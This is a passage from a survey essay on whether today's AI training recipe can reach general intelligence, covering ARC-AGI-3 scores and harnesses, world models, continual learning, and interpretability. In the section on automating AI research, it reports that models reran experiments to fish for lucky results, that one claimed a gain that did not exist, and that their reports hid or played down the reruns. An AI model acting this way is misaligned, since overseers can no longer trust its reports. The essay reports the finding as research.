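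Repeatedly applying one network isn't essential either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the examples in both the practice puzzles and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. By late 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

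These networks reach moderate scores without training on internet text, but they can only do ARC puzzles. Their designers also chose the architecture and training with those puzzles in mind, and such choices count as priors by Chollet's measure.

One useful prior is which cells in a grid touch. A language model usually receives a grid as rows of digits, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are at least 30 tokens apart. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated the grids as pictures instead. They placed each grid on a larger canvas at varying sizes and positions, and trained a vision transformer on ARC puzzles alone. They reached about 60% on ARC-AGI-1 by using test-time training and combining the predictions of several networks.

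People find the puzzles easy partly because their visual system is suited to shapes in space. Language models took the same test with much less suitable priors, so some of their early failures may be weak evidence about their reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) goes further and argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC's newest test, ARC-AGI-3.

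### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. To win, the player has to explore, work out what the actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes:

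Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and the ratio can't exceed 1.15. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matched the human figure on the first two levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2) / 15 = 20%.

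The foundation says people can solve all the games, but it kept any game that at least two of ten testers finished. An individual may therefore fail quite often.

At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two slightly later models often noticed what an action did without seeing how it could help. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that it could rotate a container and dip it in paint, but never combined the two to make the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Prior knowledge misled them much as the princess misled the human players in Dubey and colleagues' game.

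GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. These scores come from games that the foundation keeps private and designs to differ from the public ones.

With OpenAI's methods, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Astra also invented a compact notation as it played, which it used for notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. This invention fits the earlier evidence that networks can develop symbolic methods through training.

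### Forgetting after every move

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness mattered so much. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its low score puzzled OpenAI. The researchers found two causes:

1. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
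2. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. The model then lost its early observations as well.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

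Astra's results suggest that remembering earlier thoughts mattered more than thinking for longer. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With OpenAI's memory methods, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when they selected none. There was still a gap in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with these methods and 70.3% without them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with Google's equivalent and 49.8% without it.

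Other harnesses do more than give the model a memory. The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. Its agent predicts the result of each batch of actions, so every move also tests its understanding of the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The program is a world model written in code, and with it existing models reached about 99% without any change to their weights.

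Those results may not carry over to private games. When the foundation tested a harness that researchers had built around three public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The improvement also shows that perception can't have been the whole problem, because the model received the same kind of input as before.

### Is memory part of the architecture?

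If architecture means the parts of a system and how they are connected before learning starts, it includes a store that carries information from one step to the next. Researchers count a recurrent network's state as part of its architecture, and they wouldn't test the network by erasing that state after every word. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that discards this reasoning is testing a damaged version of the system OpenAI built.

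A general-purpose code interpreter is also part of the larger system, though not part of the network. Instructions for approaching these particular games, however, contain knowledge that a person gained by studying the games, so they count as priors in Chollet's formula.

Chollet makes nearly the same distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer, but not a harness made for the benchmark. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions. But 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do, since the people in the comparison could also remember their plans.

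### What made the difference?

On the standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.43% in the spring to 62.7% in September. This is hard to reconcile with the view that playing the games requires a component that language models lack. The rise supports the current-recipe claim if Astra differs from its predecessors mainly in scale and refinement, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

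The earlier puzzles are a clearer test of scale, and scale alone failed on them. After four years of larger models, GPT-4o scored only 5%, while program search, test-time training and reasoning each brought large gains. According to the foundation, the base models of March 2026, which answer without reasoning first, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. So some form of search or adaptation during the test was necessary. This contradicts the view that pre-training is enough, but not the views of McGrew and Amodei, who include reasoning or goal-directed training in the recipe.

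This ingredient can be a separate program that generates and tests candidate rules, or a model can do the same in its own written reasoning. The foundation points out that outside researchers first got GPT-3 to write out intermediate steps, and that OpenAI later trained o1 to do this. Building executable world models may also shift from an outside technique to something models do themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built its own maze solvers and models of moving guards.

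A more deflating explanation is that companies trained their models on similar problems. A computer can check ARC answers, so a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. The foundation thinks something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours.

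This kind of practice explains less about ARC-AGI-3. The private games are meant to have little in common with the public ones, so memorised solutions would be of little use. Astra could still have learned how to explore and test its guesses by practising on many other games, just as Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine words by training on thousands of invented languages. That would be a real ability, but it would have come from a great deal of experience.

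The scoring counts only actions within the game, so it leaves out that experience. Astra has therefore shown that a trained system can learn a new game in fewer actions than a person, which is what matters to someone who wants to use it. Chollet's full measure would also count its training, and by that measure Astra might still be a much less efficient learner than the people it beat.

The games are also more predictable than most real-life problems. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. For these reasons, ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas.

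## What would a recipe for general intelligence have to contain?

Most work lasts longer and is less predictable than the games in ARC-AGI-3. Suppose an agent takes over a greenhouse it has never seen, with a single instruction to grow as many tomatoes as it can over two years. It would have to do at least six things:

1. Predict what its actions will do. If it opens the vents on a frosty night, the seedlings die, and it can't afford to learn this by trying. It needs a world model.
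2. Plan. A harvest in July depends on sowing in March, so the agent has to compare whole sequences of actions.
3. Explore. Nobody has told it which beds drain badly, so some of its actions have to be worth taking for the information alone.
4. Remember. It can't tell from looking at a plant what it fed the plant last month.
5. Keep learning after training. A new pest may behave like nothing in its training data.
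6. Set itself goals. The tomatoes come months after the decisions that produce them, so it needs nearer targets, such as strong roots by April, to judge whether it is learning anything useful.

One part of a system could do several of these jobs. If the system can learn to do them in training, designers may not have to build any of them in.

### Does a competent agent need a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without having learned how its environment works. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent could look and react without storing a description of it. Brooks's argument would remove the first item from the list.

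In this set-up, each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent is competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof extracts the world model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with an unknown probability. The agent has to pull the lever 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: at most 50 openings, or more than 50. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If we repeat the offer with other numbers and its choice switches at about 70, the hatch must open about 70% of the time. Similar questions about every action in every state give a complete model, with a guaranteed limit on its error:

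|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate. Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one. The estimate is then within 0.075 of P if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and within 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001.

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. If it has to press one of two buttons to light a lamp, it needs to know which one works more often, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

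They also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the models recovered from them. The models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which a gardener can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view. The theorem establishes only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers also call video generators and learned simulators "world models", as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but a competent agent needn't contain one of those.

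Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models. It could equally be a reason not to, because any training that produces a competent agent will also produce a world model. The better argument for building one in is that the agent might then need less experience to become competent.

### Practising in imagination

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. To get a diamond, a player has to make a series of better and better pickaxes. It takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

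1. A network learns to compress each video frame into a set of numbers from which it can redraw the frame, even when parts of the frame are hidden.
2. A transformer learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It starts with random noise and refines it in four passes, so it can settle on one possible future. This avoids the blurred average of several futures that LeCun warned about.
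3. The same transformer learns to predict what the recorded players did next and when they completed any of 20 tasks, which count as rewards. The agent can now imitate the players.
4. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chooses actions and the transformer generates what would happen next, including any reward. Another small network estimates the rewards still to come.
5. The learning rule makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and less probable if it led to less. A penalty stops the agent from straying too far from what people do.

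The researchers then put Dreamer 4 into 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning only from recordings. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, which had already learned from far more data, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games.

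Dreamer 4 needed few records of the players' actions to learn what those actions do. With mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full records would have added. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had video but no action records, with roughly three quarters of the benefit of full records. So an agent may be able to learn most of its world model by watching, as long as it gets some experience of acting.

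The agent still depends on people for its long-range plan, because the researchers gave it the sequence of tasks that leads to a diamond. Its world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else. An agent that practises only inside its world model can't discover that the model is wrong. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), could detect such errors because it learned by playing the real game. It found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human recordings.

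### Looking ahead before each move

An agent can also use its world model to plan while it plays. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, gave a program of this kind about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. It works like this:

1. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, the state.
2. Another predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. Training pushes the predicted state towards the one that the first network computes from the real next screen, much as in a JEPA.
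3. Two further networks suggest promising actions and estimate future reward.
4. Before each move, the program picks several actions and imagines where they lead. It drops the worse half, looks further ahead with the rest, and repeats this until one action remains.
5. Training moves the network's first suggestions towards the results of this search, so the next search starts from better ones.
6. The program also goes back over old experience and uses its current model to re-estimate how good each situation was. It can therefore learn more from the same two hours.

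On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the program averaged 2.43 across the 26 games, with a median of 1.29. Two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, contributed about two fifths of that average. The program beat the human score in 15 games. In Frostbite, the igloo game, it got only a quarter of the way from random play to the human score. In Private Eye, it scored about 100 points, compared with nearly 70,000 for the human.

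It scored zero in Freeway, where a chicken earns a point only after crossing a busy road. Simpler programs that don't plan ahead scored about 25. An agent can't plan towards a reward it has never found, which probably explains both this result and the one in Private Eye. An agent with a world model and a planner therefore still needs to explore.

These results are good evidence that machines can learn some tasks as quickly as people, even without a person's prior knowledge. But the tasks are fast games with frequent feedback, and the program starts from scratch in each one, so what it learns in one game never helps with the next.

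Richard Sutton thinks the main gap is that no system yet learns a model and then plans with it, as he says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. However, EfficientZero V2 does this. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, makes the more defensible claim that no system does this with abstractions it has found for itself. A traveller can plan to fly to another city without thinking about each muscle movement, whereas EfficientZero V2 plans one button press at a time.

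### Exploration and goals

Language models can plan at a higher level, because they learn many abstractions from human text. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google model the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which takes many more steps than finding a diamond. Nobody assigned roles or suggested a plan. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and shared what they learned. They died 605 times and won after 27 hours, the last 13 in the dragon's territory.

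This is strong evidence that a general model can plan for more than a day and find its own subgoals without a built-in planner. But perception was much easier for these agents than for Dreamer 4, because they acted through a code library instead of reading pixels and moving a mouse. They also played a game that people have written a great deal about, so the private games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of exploration. GPT-6 Astra's results on those games suggest that training can also supply much of the ability to explore.

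Planning gets less reliable when mistakes have worse consequences. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models win this card game at least 90% of the time on its easiest setting but at most 20% on its hardest.

If rewards are rare, the training objective needs to encourage exploration. A designer can reward an agent for surprising observations, but the agent may then keep watching television static, which it can never predict. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions avoids this, because its predictions of static never improve.

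Some part of the objective has to come from outside the agent. An agent can learn which subgoals are useful by checking whether they bring the final goal closer, but it can't check the final goal this way. In animals, this part of the objective comes from evolved reward signals. In current AI systems, designers choose the training rewards and users supply the tasks. The first five items on the list might all come from general methods, but the objective can't come entirely from learning.

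### What notes can replace

An agent also needs somewhere to store memories. The architecture can provide this through attention or recurrent states, or the harness can provide it by saving files and summaries. The agent can learn what to store and when to look it up, but the first tests on ARC-AGI-3 showed that it can't learn to use a store that the harness erases.

In late 2026, commercial language models depend almost entirely on such stores to learn on the job, because their weights usually stay fixed during use. Notes can hold facts, plans and any skill that the agent can write as a program, so the Minecraft agents could gain new skills without any change to their weights.

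Other skills are hard to write down. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note telling them to do this would not have replaced the practice. A model also has to interpret a note with concepts it already has, which may be a problem if the job requires new ones.

### Why new learning erases old skills

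The alternative is to keep changing the weights, but this tends to destroy what a network has already learned. Suppose a network takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 when the inputs are (1, 0), using the weights (2, 0). It now has to learn to output 5 when the inputs are (1, 1).

Its current answer is 2, and both weights affect it equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (3.5, 1.5). The new answer is right, but the old inputs now produce 3.5 instead of 2. The weights (2, 3) would have produced both correct answers, but training didn't find them because the loss included only the new example. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, so training on a new example can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

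Training on both the old example and the new one does find (2, 3). But a model that has learned from trillions of tokens would have to keep training on a good sample of them. Another method is to wait for a lot of new data. Javed says that the company behind the coding tool Cursor collects examples from many users and updates its model in large batches. This does less damage, but it doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

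Sutton and Javed propose giving each weight its own step size. If w₁ has a very small step size, nearly all the change happens in w₂, and the network ends up close to (2, 3). It is hard to know which weights to protect, so the network would have to learn the step sizes during training, along with the weights.

Step sizes alone aren't always enough. Suppose the old lesson is to answer 2 for (1, 1), with weights (1, 1), and the new one is to answer 3 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the new answer, so it has to rise to 3, and the answer for (1, 1) becomes 4 whatever the step sizes are. A spare unit that responds only to the new inputs would solve this.

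Sutton's second proposal is an algorithm called continual backprop, which trains a network in the usual way but keeps adding spare units with random weights. Training then determines which of these units are useful. Ordinary networks start with random weights but get no new ones later. Sutton argues that training uses up this initial variety, which gradually makes it harder for them to learn anything new.

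He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". This is a prediction, because nobody has yet shown that these methods work in a frontier model. Javed says an existing model can't simply adopt them, because a model has to learn its step sizes from the start of training. A full test would therefore require training a large model from scratch.

They base their view that agents must keep learning on the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Any world model is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. This is a convincing argument that an agent has to update something, but not necessarily its weights, since a very good system of notes might be enough.

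### Do models improve with practice?

Epoch AI has tested how much current models can learn without changes to their weights by having them repeatedly play part of Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. Epoch AI says that an experienced person takes two to four hours to play through this part and may need dozens of attempts to master the game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign of learning. Frontier models did no better after 30 attempts and scored far below expert players.

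GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports, Astra had exploited one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Its scores were evidence that it could find a weakness in the game, but a model that scores perfectly from the start has no room to improve with practice.

The first clear improvement came from three later models. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 got substantially better over ten attempts. They probably made better use of earlier games and notes. Only months before, a test had found almost no improvement. The new result counts against the view that a model with fixed weights can't learn on the job. But ten attempts would take a person only 20 to 40 hours, and knowing whether the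 models were still improving after 100 would be more informative.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures how agents improve during very long tasks. Their average progress, plotted on a logarithmic time scale, is slow, then fast, then slow again. The speed of learning appears to double about every three months across generations of models. But an agent can learn quickly within one task and carry nothing over to the next.

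### Five complete proposals

Several researchers have proposed designs that would cover the whole list. LeCun's 2022 plan divides an agent into modules, including perception, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that chooses actions and a cost module that judges outcomes. In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed searching automatically for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments instead of designing them by hand. The table compares these plans with those of Sutton and Byrnes and with scaling up the present recipe.

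| Proposal | World model and planning | Learning after training | Source of goals | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's modular agent | A separate model predicts abstract states, and the actor searches it for good plans | Practised plans turn into quick reactions | Built-in costs and a learned critic | Agents that predict abstract states will master the physical world, and token predictors of any size won't |
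| Sutton's continual learner | The agent learns both from its own experience, with abstractions it finds itself | Weights never stop changing | A reward, plus subtasks the agent invents | The longer a job lasts, the further these agents will pull ahead of models with fixed weights |
| Byrnes's brain-like agent | A cortex-like learner builds the model and plans with it | Continuous, by an algorithm nobody has found yet | A hardwired steering subsystem | One new algorithm will reach human level on a human's amount of data and a single gaming chip |
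| Clune's automatic search | Whatever works best in the search | The search favours systems that learn quickly | Performance in an ever-growing set of generated environments | Automatically discovered recipes will beat hand-designed ones |
| Scaling the present recipe | Both develop as networks learn to predict text and earn rewards | Notes, long contexts and regular retraining | Trainers' rewards and users' instructions | All six abilities will keep improving without any new kind of ingredient |

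Scaling has the best record so far, because scaled systems already do everything on the list to some degree. But they can still fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

Dreamer 4 supports LeCun's emphasis on learning a world model from video, but it is weaker evidence for abstract prediction because its representations keep enough detail to redraw every frame. The board game results make Sutton's prediction less likely for jobs that last a week, though not for those that last years. Byrnes's prediction is the boldest, and it would be easy to confirm if someone found the algorithm, but a failure to find it proves little.

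Clune's approach is expensive because the search has to train every candidate to find out how good it is. If one training run costs a million dollars, trying 10,000 recipes costs ten billion. Researchers can search with small networks instead, but the best recipe for a small network may not work as well in a large one, as happened with the Evolved Transformer.

These proposals could also be compatible. A scaled-up language model might carry out Clune's search far more cleverly than trial and error, and find the algorithm that Byrnes expects. The claim that the current recipe is enough would then be false, because general intelligence would have needed a new ingredient, even though the current recipe produced the system that found it.

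### Can AI find the missing ingredients?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this possibility. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training a model after pre-training. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips but had no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

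On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention Sol's.

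The human method was hard for the models to implement as well as to come up with. GPT-6 Astra had learned about the method from its training data and rebuilt part of it. Its score was the highest of any model but still below that of the original method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad results.

This was a single invention, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of AI researchers use narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check. When agents instead spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, they did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

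Agents do better at refining existing methods than at finding new ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one component of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run more than 15% faster than the best human version. An expert said the strategy was similar to what people had used but better executed. By contrast, people found Muon, a new learning rule that cut the time to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

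Models have also tried to improve the harnesses that agents use for ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports that their changes raised scores on new games by 2.8 points on average. The plausible range was from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so the true effect could be zero.

These weak results are surprising given the mathematical proofs of 2026, which required new ideas as well as careful execution. Feedback may explain the difference. A proof checker quickly gives a definite answer, whereas a training experiment takes hours and can look successful by luck. A better method of continual learning would be even harder to find, because its advantage might not show until an agent had worked for months.

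## Does knowing the recipe explain intelligence?

If a company trained a generally intelligent system and published its code and data, other people could build another one. They might still be unable to say how it worked. Researchers disagree about whether the recipe would count as an explanation of intelligence.

### The case for the recipe

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and everything the network has ever experienced. It is still unclear what more they would need before they could say they understood it.

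In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that the recipe may be the best understanding available. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can learn what the code does. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can usefully explain how these distinguish a cat from a dog.

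Lillicrap and Kording expect that a system as capable as a person can't be compressed into a short description that works. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. Everyday knowledge is probably even harder to compress, because so much of it consists of unrelated facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and a famous song is about red ones, but nobody could work out either fact from the other. The system's architecture, objective and learning rule, however, might fit on a few pages. These are also more useful to an engineer than the weights, which only do the task they were trained for. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

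But the recipe is short only if we leave out the data. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 160 trillion bits, while a model with 5 trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 80 trillion. With the training text included, the recipe is about twice as long as the network. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could take in the data, so a recipe can only refer to it.

The way a system uses a long list of facts can also have a short explanation. For example, the method for finding a name in a long phone book is short. One paragraph can describe the three stages by which Llama3-70B continues a pattern of words, though it couldn't contain everything the model knows.

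### What training found

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, combine the two angles using formulas from trigonometry, and choose the answer whose angle fitted best. When the researchers removed these angles from its internal signals, it could no longer add.

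The recipe was a small transformer, a loss that penalised wrong answers, weight decay and a set of sums. Few people would have guessed from this that the network would use rotations to add. But this mechanism doesn't explain why the network stopped relying on memorised answers. Weight decay drove that change, which was a case of grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a change typically comes with a fall in the model's internal complexity. We therefore need the recipe to explain how the network became able to add and the mechanism to explain how it adds.

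Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain whole language models in this way. In 2025, Amodei wrote that several breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. But a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

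If Lillicrap and Kording are right, we should expect this difficulty, but the retreat is only modest evidence for their argument. Lindsey gives other reasons for the retreat, such as the growing need to investigate misbehaving models. The team is also studying models at higher levels of description, which makes sense only if a shorter, less complete account is possible.

### What "emerges" can mean

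People who favour the recipe often say that intelligence emerges from it. Sometimes they mean only that nobody planned the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that use the word this way for numerical understanding, analogies and world models. Nearly everything a language model can do is emergent in this sense. But whether an ability counts as emergent then depends on the designer, not the network. If Nanda had predicted the rotations before training, they would not have been emergent, even though the network would have been the same.

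"Emergent" can also mean sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is one example. The middle column below shows the scores that Krakauer and colleagues report. The last column shows the share of digits a model would need to get right to reach each score, if every answer had four digits and mistakes were independent.

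| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The jump from 8% to 80% becomes a smaller rise from 53% to 95%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric made many abilities seem to appear suddenly in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy can jump while the probability a model gives to the right tokens rises smoothly.

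The metric doesn't explain every jump in scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. The scores still started to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a reason why some jumps in ability are real. It studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times from different random starting weights. Abilities appeared abruptly when a network learned the attention patterns that a task needed, and the timing was partly random. The paper also describes earlier work in which some networks of a given size solved a task reliably while others failed entirely, with more succeeding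 at larger sizes. Suppose two networks in ten succeed at one size, five at the next and eight at the one after that. Average performance would rise smoothly even though each network either solves the task or fails.

Krakauer and colleagues prefer a definition of emergence from physics, which doesn't require a property to appear suddenly. An emergent property allows a shorter description that still makes good predictions. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without following each molecule. The rotations seem to meet this definition, since a few angles replace thousands of weights.

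Krakauer and colleagues describe emergent intelligence as doing "more with less". They doubt that language models have it, and compare the models to calculators. The comparison looks much weaker after the proofs of 2026, because a calculator can't find a method that nobody gave it. But it took about 10,000 agents to find the Navier–Stokes proof, which supports their doubt that the models do more with less.

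Anyone with an artificial network's code, data and starting weights can run the training and see what abilities result, though there is often no quicker way to find out. The stronger claim that nobody could predict an ability even with complete knowledge of the parts is therefore false for artificial networks.

*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) goes further and calls emergence a third factor in the brain, besides genes and experience. Its main example is the nerve fibres that grow from the eye and reach their target in more or less random order. Spontaneous activity then changes the connections, which changes the activity, until neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. But the starting connections and the learning rule together produce this arrangement, so emergence is their interaction rather than an extra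 ingredient.

### Same recipe, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks can differ when they share a recipe. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

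More experience didn't reliably solve the problem. Networks that had first trained on a far larger collection of images varied less on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days the infection lasts. The rate is 0.3 both when β is 1.3 and D is 1 and when β is 0.4 and D is 10, so early data can't distinguish the two epidemics. But about 3% of people are infected at the peak of the first, and about 40% at the peak of the second.

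These experiments are from 2020, but the more recent language models that either solved a task or failed it show the same problem. These results limit the descriptive claim without refuting it. The recipe explained very well why all 50 networks could recognise photographs, but it explained poorly why some of them coped better with pixelation. Adding the random seed to the recipe would let anyone reproduce a particular network, but they would have to look inside it to find out what it does differently.

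### Is the recipe view empty?

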